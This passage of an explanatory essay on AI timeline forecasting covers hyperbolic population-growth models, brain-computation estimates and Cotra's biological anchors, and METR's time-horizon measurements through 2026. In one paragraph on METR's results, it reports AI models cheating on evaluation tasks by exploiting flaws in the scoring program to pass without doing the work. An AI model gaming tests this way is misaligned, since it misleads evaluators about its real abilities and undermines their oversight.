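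Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound but that it was a mistake to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a universal law. He parodies the mistake by extending Japan's current rate of population loss to the whole world, which would leave the planet empty on Tuesday 5 May 3108. Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports that he recommends the same caution about AI, where rapid progress may be real without leading to constant acceleration. The warning is fair, but it applies to any extrapolation. Judging whether a particular pattern was temporary requires knowing what produced it.

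### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues said little about how cooperation makes a population grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave a more definite mechanism. It needs three assumptions:

1. People work a fixed amount of land, so output is *Ap*^α, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is the population and α is less than 1. Each extra worker adds less than the one before.
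2. Population grows until income per person is down to subsistence. Better technology therefore produces more people and leaves each of them about as poor as before.
3. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and any number of people can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to *p*.

The second assumption ties the growth rate of population to that of technology, and the third ties the growth rate of technology to the number of people. Together they make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with *k* = 1; the 1960 fit gave *k* = 0.990.

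Inventions may get harder to find as technology advances. In Kremer's model, this slows the acceleration of growth but does not necessarily end it, because each advance also adds people who can look for the next one. Growth remains hyperbolic unless the difficulty rises fast enough to fully offset the effect of the larger population.

Kremer tested the model in two ways. He first compared the growth rate of world population with its size from one million BC to 1990, and found that they rose roughly in proportion until the 1960s. He then compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, which rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology and denser populations. By about 1500 the Old World ranked first in both, followed by the Americas, Australia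 and Tasmania, and everyone on Flinders Island had died out.

I find nothing circular in the second test, since it doesn't depend on guesses about ancient population growth.

The second test is stronger for that reason, but it only ranks five cases, and the Old World had other advantages, such as more plants and animals suitable for farming. The test supports the claim that larger connected populations innovate faster. Forecasting a date requires the more exact claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to population, and only the first test provides evidence for or against that.

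Kremer did not predict a singularity. His model assumes that people have fewer children once they become rich enough, so population growth in the model speeds up for most of history and then slows down, as it did in reality.

### Restarting the loop

The writer Scott Alexander based an argument about AI on this failure in an April 2019 essay, also released as an episode of the SSC Podcast (2019). He credits most of the essay's good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and calls it very speculative. Alexander notes that the doubling time of world output had been shrinking for thousands of years but stopped shrinking around 1960, just when population stopped following its earlier growth curve. He thinks the change in population growth caused the change in output growth.

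In the old loop, extra output became food, which supported more people, some of whom had ideas that raised output again. After fertility fell, extra output went into higher living standards and machines. A tractor can replace farm workers but can't invent anything, so the loop broke. AI systems that do research could restore it, because extra output would buy more computers to run them and their ideas would raise output again. The AI wouldn't have to be much smarter than people, because the acceleration comes from being able to increase the number of researchers quickly.

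This explains the past well, since it accounts for both the long acceleration and its end. It is also consistent with the view of the critics of 1960 that the old process stopped.

The argument that AI could restart the feedback loop loses most of the hyperbola's appeal as a way to date a singularity. Von Foerster's constants describe how quickly new ideas led to human population growth, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly companies can turn money into AI systems that do research. A restarted loop would have its own constants and its own *t*₀. A forecaster would first need to estimate when the AI would arrive, using evidence other than population history.

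Alexander also acknowledges that growth didn't accelerate after 1960, even though the share of people working as researchers kept rising. He suggests that the easy discoveries had already been made. If so, adding AI researchers might also achieve less than the old pattern implies, depending on how fast discoveries get harder.

### Later dates from economic output

Forecasters since von Foerster have mostly added economic output to the population record. Output can in principle keep accelerating after population stops doing so, so including it avoids the most obvious reason the 1960 forecast failed.

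In *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette modelled population, world output and long series of share prices with curves that become infinite at a finite date. They allowed for oscillations around each curve that speed up as the date approaches. The fits to the different series gave roughly the same date, 2052, give or take ten years.

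Population, output and share prices all depend on one another, so that agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The oscillations also add constants to the formula, which makes a good fit easier to get.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already peaked, around 1970. They argued that no real system reaches infinity, so growth has to depart from the curve beforehand, and that the 80 years between the peak and 2052 are only about 4% of the two thousand years they studied. On this reading, 2052 marks a transition to a new pattern of growth, which might be slower. Either a slowdown or a speed-up would then support the theory, so it is hard to say what population trend over the next few decades would count against it.

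The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, did without a hyperbola. He fitted two million years of estimated world product with a series of exponential stages:

| Stage | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

Hanson's doubling time for industry is shorter than the world economy's actual doubling time because in his model farming still slows total growth. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next stage brought a similar jump, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Each stage had multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over, which Hanson concluded "weakly suggests" a new stage within the next century.

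Hanson's model supports a date only weakly, because it rests on two past transitions and the date is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. A 250-fold increase is about eight doublings, which take 50 years at the industrial rate in the table and nearly 190 years if the world economy grows by 3% a year. Unlike the hyperbolic models, his model allows growth to stay steady for generations and then jump, so the absence of acceleration since the 1960s is not strong evidence that no jump is coming.

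The most careful of these forecasts is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, going back to 10,000 BC. In his model the growth rate tends to rise with output, as in Kremer's, but random shocks also push output up or down. He estimated the strength of this tendency and the size of the shocks together, then ran the model forward from the present many times. Output becomes infinite in a different year in each run, and the median year is 2047.

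Roodman's model improves on von Foerster's curve by including randomness. Von Foerster's approach treats every departure from the trend as error in the data, while Roodman can estimate how unlikely each period's growth was given what came before. Growth was faster than his model predicted in the nineteenth century and slower in recent decades.

Roodman takes that as a problem for the model. The model assumes that each period's shock is independent of the last, but in the actual record surprises in the same direction come in runs. If the recent run of slow growth has a lasting cause, such as low fertility, 2047 is too early. He also says that output can't become infinite. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up to the model, some paths ended in collapse. He reads the infinities as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable and that another economic explosion is possible,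 most plausibly through AI, rather than as a forecast of a singularity in 2047.

### Whether the early data can show a hyperbola

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the whole approach in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He doubted that growth sped up steadily in proportion to the size of the economy. It may instead have accelerated on a few occasions, each with its own causes, chiefly during the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The two accounts look much alike on a chart covering ten thousand years. Telling them apart requires knowing whether growth was gradually speeding up between those two events, and the estimates for that period are largely guesses.

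Guesses about early population differ enough to affect the case for accelerating growth. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people in AD 1, while later estimates range from about 170 million to 400 million. The 1978 historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer relied on, shows the population growing from 170 million to 265 million over the next thousand years, or 0.044% a year. A United Nations series shows it growing from 300 million to 310 million, or about 0.003% a year. The atlas's rate is compatible with a gradual acceleration, while the United Nations rate is close to zero.

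The same problem affects a popular argument for the hyperbola, that people in almost any era could have predicted its date. Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, and Alexander writes that an ancient Egyptian or a Roman would have predicted the early twenty-first century. Birchenall calculates instead that an observer in 200 BC who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. These claims can't all be right, and we would expect them to disagree if the answer depends on which reconstruction of the ancient world one uses.

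The best reply is to set the ancient data aside. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, population grew by 0.33% a year between 1700 and 1750 and by 0.61% a year between 1850 and 1900. Von Foerster's formula closely matches these rates, giving 0.33% and 0.65% for the midpoints of those periods. Growth also picked up too gradually to be easily explained by a single jump at the Industrial Revolution. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, also finds the formula extraordinarily accurate from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*.

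But this reply gives up much of the original claim. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the curve with population data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found that growth was roughly exponential at first, gradually became faster than exponential, and was hyperbolic only from about 1700. He attributes the hyperbolic period to industry and fossil fuels. The fitted singularity for that period is 2030, close to the 1960 result, but this century's data depart from the curve, and he now expects population to peak around 2030 instead. That peak looks much too early, since the United Nations projects growth until the 2080s. His account of the past is more useful here than his forecast, because it suggests that hyperbolic growth was a pattern that lasted about 260 years rather than a law covering all of history.

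If Yakovenko is right about the past, Garfinkel's objection largely undermines the forecast dates. Roodman's date of 2047 relies on treating the farming and industrial eras as parts of one process. A forecaster who uses only the industrial era has to explain why a pattern that broke down half a century ago should resume on its old schedule. Growth could still accelerate again, since it has sped up enormously before, but Garfinkel's version of history gives no way to work out when.

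## The case from the computing power of the brain

Forecasters who distrust long historical curves can measure machines against the human brain instead. The brain already thinks at human level, so an estimate of how much computing it does supplies the threshold that a hardware trend lacks. The argument usually has three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a second the brain performs, or how many a computer would need to do the same work.
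2. Extend the trend in computing prices to find the year when that much computing becomes affordable.
3. Assume that human-level AI arrives in that year or soon after.

The third step needs the most defence, because a computer as powerful as a brain is no use without the right software. Some forecasters assume that programmers will write efficient software, which keeps the hardware requirement low. Others assume that programmers will understand very little and copy the brain in detail, which needs far more hardware.

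### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from a piece of the brain whose job programmers had already learned to imitate. The retina is a thin sheet of about 100 million neurons at the back of the eye. A million nerve fibres run from it to the rest of the brain, and each one signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec scaled up from there:

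1. The retina makes its million detections about ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, since nobody had measured the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

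The estimate equals only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, as the robot-vision programs did for the retina.

In 1988 Moravec expected the hardware for human-level AI before 2010. Ten years later he still thought the largest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade, but he no longer thought that date was the important one. He argued that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what any person can do, so human-level machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about 1,000 dollars, which he expected in the 2020s. He gave a less exact date for the machines themselves, writing that at the current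 rate computers would overtake people within another half century, even at the things people do best, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination.

Moravec expected software to keep up because of the history of AI research. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but AI programs still ran at about a million instructions a second, because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. He compared that speed to the power of an insect's brain. From 1990 the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country. The pattern suggests that hardware had limited the field, but it can't show that hardware was the only limit. The skills that had improved by 1998 were also mostly forms of perception, for which the retina is a good model.

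### Counting connections or copying them

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, collected more than a dozen estimates of the brain's capacity, most of them calculated by multiplying counts of its parts. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate is typical. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he was using 10¹⁶ for a machine that does what the brain does, and he based his 2029 forecast on that figure. He estimated that a full simulation, detailed enough to copy a particular person's mind, would need about 10¹⁹.

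Sandberg and Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied whole brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a brain and build a software model faithful enough to behave like the original. The researchers would need to know how the brain's parts affect one another, but not why their arrangement produces intelligence. Emulation would therefore replace most of the problem of designing intelligent software with the problem of scanning a brain, but it would require much more computing power.

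The additional computing power needed depends on the level of detail. The roadmap estimates the FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) needed at each of eight levels, and the earliest year when suitable hardware would be available on each of two trends. Computing per dollar was growing tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Commodity trend | Supercomputer trend |
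|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Firing of each neuron, state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Also voltages and ion channels within neurons | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Also concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
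| Also where the complexes are | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Sandberg and Bostrom label both sets of dates as the earliest for a budget of $1 million. But the supercomputer dates appear to start from Roadrunner, which passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million. On that trend, a $1 million machine would reach each level about seven years later than the date listed in the table.

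In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between the second and fourth rows. Across those rows, the computing requirement varies ten-millionfold and the date varies by 25 or 45 years, depending on the trend. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to track protein complexes. The first emulation could need more detail than later ones, because nobody would yet know which details to leave out.

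Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the level of detail in the third row is sufficient, it should be possible to emulate a human brain before the middle of the century. On the commodity trend, this requires a billion-dollar project, which would bring the date forward 19 years, from 2068 to 2049. They also assumed that there is some level below which the brain's finer details don't matter, and if there isn't, emulation is infeasible at any price.

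### Carlsmith's four methods

AI forecasters need to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to do the brain's tasks as well as a brain does, not how much it would need to copy one. Carlsmith (2020) addressed this narrower question for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

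- The mechanistic method counts the brain's signals. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ of them cross synapses, the junctions between neurons, each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith argued that the brain's other signalling processes would not add much.
- The functional method is Moravec's. It takes a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up.
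- The limit method uses physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. To turn this into a ceiling on FLOP/s, one must also assume how many bits each operation erases.
- The communication method infers the brain's computing from how much information its parts exchange. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gets between about 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s this way.

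In the summary Open Philanthropy published, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. His central figure lies between Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. The three estimates aren't independent, since Carlsmith drew on the same kinds of evidence as his predecessors, but the mechanistic and functional methods gave roughly similar results when they could have differed widely.

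### How far a thousandfold error moves the date

Carlsmith's range is very wide, but an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date much less than one might expect. The same was true of changing Kurzweil's threshold for 2045, and for the same reason.

Suppose a fixed budget buys 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2030, and the amount it buys doubles every two years. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the hardware date is 2030. If it takes 10¹⁸, which is 1,000 times as much, the date is ten doublings, or twenty years, later, in 2050. If it takes only 10¹², the date is 2010. A thousandfold change in the estimate moves the date by ten doubling times, which is 11 years on the roadmap's supercomputer trend and 19 on its commodity trend. Since a mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a person, by the same arithmetic mouse emulation would come 11 or 19 years before human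 emulation.

An uncertainty of twenty years is tolerable when asking whether human-level AI will arrive this century, but much too large when choosing between 2030 and 2050. The published estimates also differ by far more than a factor of 1,000. Sandberg and Bostrom's collection includes a figure of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second from the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who also scaled up from the retina, and one of 10²⁸ FLOP/s from a calculation that treats the protein tubes inside neurons as switches. The lowest and highest of these figures are sixteen orders of magnitude apart, which is equivalent to 59 years on the faster trend and 102 on the slower one.

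### The computing needed to train a mind

All of these estimates concern the computing needed to run a mind. But a brain also has to learn, and AI developers likewise use far more computing to train a model than to answer a single question with it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore asked when a developer could afford to train a sufficiently capable model. She posted her *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called the biological anchors model, in September 2020 and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

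The event she forecast is transformative AI. In her model this means a single trained model, many copies of which would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast begins with a question about 2020: how many FLOP would it have taken to train such a model with the methods of that year? Cotra looked for processes in biology that might correspond to training a brain, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. Epoch AI gives these central values in a summary of the model:

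| Anchor | What stands in for training | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
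| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computing than the anchors imply | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra's central value is 10,000 times higher. She adjusted the figure partly because engineers' first attempts at copying nature tend to be much less efficient than nature, and partly because the unadjusted figure would imply that AI systems already trained by 2020 had a good chance of being transformative, which they were not. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode worm.

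The three horizon anchors have 65% of the total weight. They assume a neural network that does about as much computing per second of experience as a brain, and they use measured relationships between a network's size and the amount of training data it needs. They differ in effective horizon length, Cotra's term for roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run research projects. Each step up in the table lengthens the horizon a thousandfold and raises the training requirement by a factor of about 300. Cotra named horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty, and it cannot be determined from the brain's operations per second.

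The second half of the model estimates when a developer could pay for the training. Three trends bring the date closer:

1. Better algorithms halve the FLOP needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
2. The price of computing halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling a millionfold.
3. From 2025 the largest training budget doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the output of the richest country.

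If algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the trends add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year. A thousandfold increase in the training requirement then delays the date by less than eight years. An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power can delay it by more. In the horizon anchors, a higher estimate implies a larger network, which needs more training data. If the data grows in proportion to the network, a brain estimate 1,000 times higher raises the training requirement a millionfold. That delays the date by about 15 years while budgets are growing (compared with 20 in the example above) and by 25 years once budgets have reached their ceiling.

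To get the probability for a given year, Cotra multiplies each anchor's weight by the share of its curve that lies below the amount of computing developers could afford that year, then adds the results. Suppose they could afford the equivalent of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the middle of the medium-horizon curve. Half of that anchor's 30% weight and nearly all of the 30% on the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors would count, giving about 45% before any contribution from the higher anchors. The median date therefore falls around when developers can afford a medium-horizon training run. The full calculation gives an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

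She thought the model probably overestimates the chance in the early years, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could get in the way, and underestimates it in later years, because researchers may by then have found methods that don't depend on scaling up those of 2020. The model's date is also only when training becomes affordable, and someone would still have to do the training.

One early reader of the draft compared the framework to the physical models behind climate forecasts, which he thought far better than extending a temperature chart or polling experts. Someone who thinks a shortage of data matters more than a shortage of computing can put that belief into the model and see how the forecast date changes. This is an advantage over Moravec's calculation, which has almost nothing to adjust. But because the model allows for so many beliefs, its results mostly reflect those of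 its user, and Cotra set the anchors' weights by her own judgement.

### The 2022 revision

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forward by ten years.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | 2050 | 2040 |

The most important reason was that she had lowered her requirements for a transformative model. In 2020 she had imagined that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. If human researchers are ten years from building an AI scientist, and AI systems make them ten times faster, they need only one more year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

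The lower bar made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had given weight to longer ones because she thought that a model would have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, and that training it to do so might take many attempts at tasks that each last hours or more. A model that speeds up AI research might not need that ability. It could learn programming inefficiently from the enormous amount of existing code, and tests give quick feedback on much programming work. She therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough.

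Cotra also moved her forecast earlier because chips and algorithms could improve faster than she had assumed. Profitable AI products would attract investment in both, and AI might do some of the research itself. Deep learning had kept improving with scale when it could have stalled, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. At 1.3 doublings a year, correcting this brings the date forward by about two and a half years. Most of the ten-year shift therefore came from her judgements about what the AI has to do and how quickly the field would move, and she did not change her estimate of how fast the brain computes.

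In 2022, however, researchers at DeepMind found that the most efficient way to train a language model of a given size uses much more data than developers had been using. Cotra bases the size of the model on the brain and then calculates how much data it needs, so the finding raised her estimate of the computation required for training. A reader objected that finding a more efficient way to train models can hardly be a reason to expect AI later. The objection is sound if the goal is a given level of performance, because the new method reaches it with less computation. It fails only if human-level ability requires a network roughly the size of the brain.

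Readers also noticed that the new forecast gives transformative AI nearly a 4% chance of arriving in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that the drop reflects an expected slowdown in the growth of training budgets. Budgets were rising quickly in 2022 because they had started low, but developers would find it hard to sustain that growth if spending tens of billions of dollars had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s. She wasn't sure exactly when the slowdown would come, and spreading it over more years would make the drop more gradual.

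Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits the model with anticipating the AI boom and finds that most of its disputed assumptions have held up, but says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". These judgements are compatible because the date depends on the speed of the three trends as well as on the anchors. If better algorithms halved the training requirement every year instead of every two and a half, the combined rate would rise from 1.3 to 1.9 doublings a year, and developers would close any given gap in about two-thirds of the time.

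## The case from measured progress in AI

The biological anchors model estimated how much computing a transformative system would need. Most forecasts that put the date within the next few years now start instead by measuring what existing AI systems can do. A forecaster scores a series of AI models on one scale, fits a trend to the scores, and finds when the trend crosses a threshold, such as the level needed to automate AI research.

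For a long time, no measure of AI ability stayed useful long enough to establish a trend. AI models soon get nearly everything right on any given benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that someone in 2013 with a chart of speech-recognition scores could have guessed the scores for 2015, but not that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got around this problem by placing tasks of every difficulty on one scale, based on how long they take people.

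### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using a success rate of 50%. The method has four steps, most of which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* summarises:

1. METR assembles software and research tasks. The original collection ran from one-second tasks to tasks of 16 hours.
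2. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts.
3. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the results.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success for each length of task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's first estimates of the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5, which the forum user tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These estimates give a *b* of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 90% success only on tasks of up to about nine minutes, and 99% only on tasks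 of up to about half a minute.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low standard and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. He's right that we learn little about reliability from the horizon, and the half-minute figure above shows how much a strict standard could matter. The standard matters less for forecasting dates. As long as *b* stays the same, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles just as often, so a higher standard delays reaching any threshold by a fixed number of doublings. Even Nathan Witkin, who rejects nearly everything else about the measure in *Against the METR graph*, accepts that the rate of improvement is similar at 80%.

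The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI works. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish tasks that take people 12 hours in a few minutes.

### The series up to 2026

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
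| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (METR's result) | At least 16 hours |

Every row except the last comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The GPT-5 figure is higher than METR's first estimate because METR changed its task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models.

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the new suite, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. The 89-day figure is based on so few models that one or two unusual ones could change it substantially.

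Part of the growth in AI time horizons may come from how they are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to o1 look less impressive, since most of it fell in the easier range. It doesn't account for the growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours in the fourteen months after o1, because difficulty does rise steadily over that range.

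The latest estimates are the least reliable. In its running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite it was using at the time. METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes to find the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and the best models of 2026 pass most of the long tasks. According to Lee, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The entry for Mythos Preview is a lower bound for the same reason.

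Cheating makes time-horizon estimates even less certain. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how such runs are counted. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if METR discards those runs. Its 50% horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure, and longer otherwise. Because the suite has few long tasks, this choice can change the estimate more than a real difference between models would. METR did not consider its June figures robust.

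METR's answer was to add harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. A drawback of longer tasks is that METR has to estimate more of the human times instead of measuring them, because few people will spend weeks on a test.

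In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much errors in the human task times matter for a forecast. METR treats each human time as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two attempts or from an educated guess. Allowing for errors in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, who work faster. If it did, the longest tasks take longer than their recorded times suggest, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

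### From sixteen hours to a working month

For 50% success, the table starts from the 16 hours of May 2026. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings, and the date depends on how long each doubling takes. For 80% success, the table starts from the 4 hours that Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives for Mythos Preview, so reaching a working month takes two more doublings.

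| Doubling time | Period it reflects | Month-long tasks at 50% | Month-long tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | March 2027 | August 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| 207 days | Roughly since 2019 | April 2028 | May 2029 |

An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon is 1.2 doublings, so it would move these dates by about three and a half months on the fastest trend and eight on the slowest. The choice of period matters more. Forecasting from the 89-day trend means assuming that whatever sped up progress after 2024 will continue. Much of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing, but they can't do that indefinitely. Progress has been faster than the 207-day trend for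 more than two years, though, so anyone who prefers that trend has to explain why the slower pace should return.

Extending the trend has worked reasonably well so far, though only over short periods. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, measured a doubling time of 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Assuming a doubling time of 170 days, he predicted that models would reach a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. The horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, and even if it doubled only every 207 days, it would reach two weeks by September 2027. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would do an eight-hour day's work by the middle of 2026, according to jessicata, a LessWrong writer who collects and grades AI predictions. On METR's 50% measure, models did so several months early.

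A model with a one-month time horizon would complete, half the time, a self-contained software task that takes a skilled person a month. Such a model would be very valuable, especially where its work is easy to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mainly by language models under human direction, suggests that planners should revise any scenario with a long timeline if AI completes multiweek software projects.

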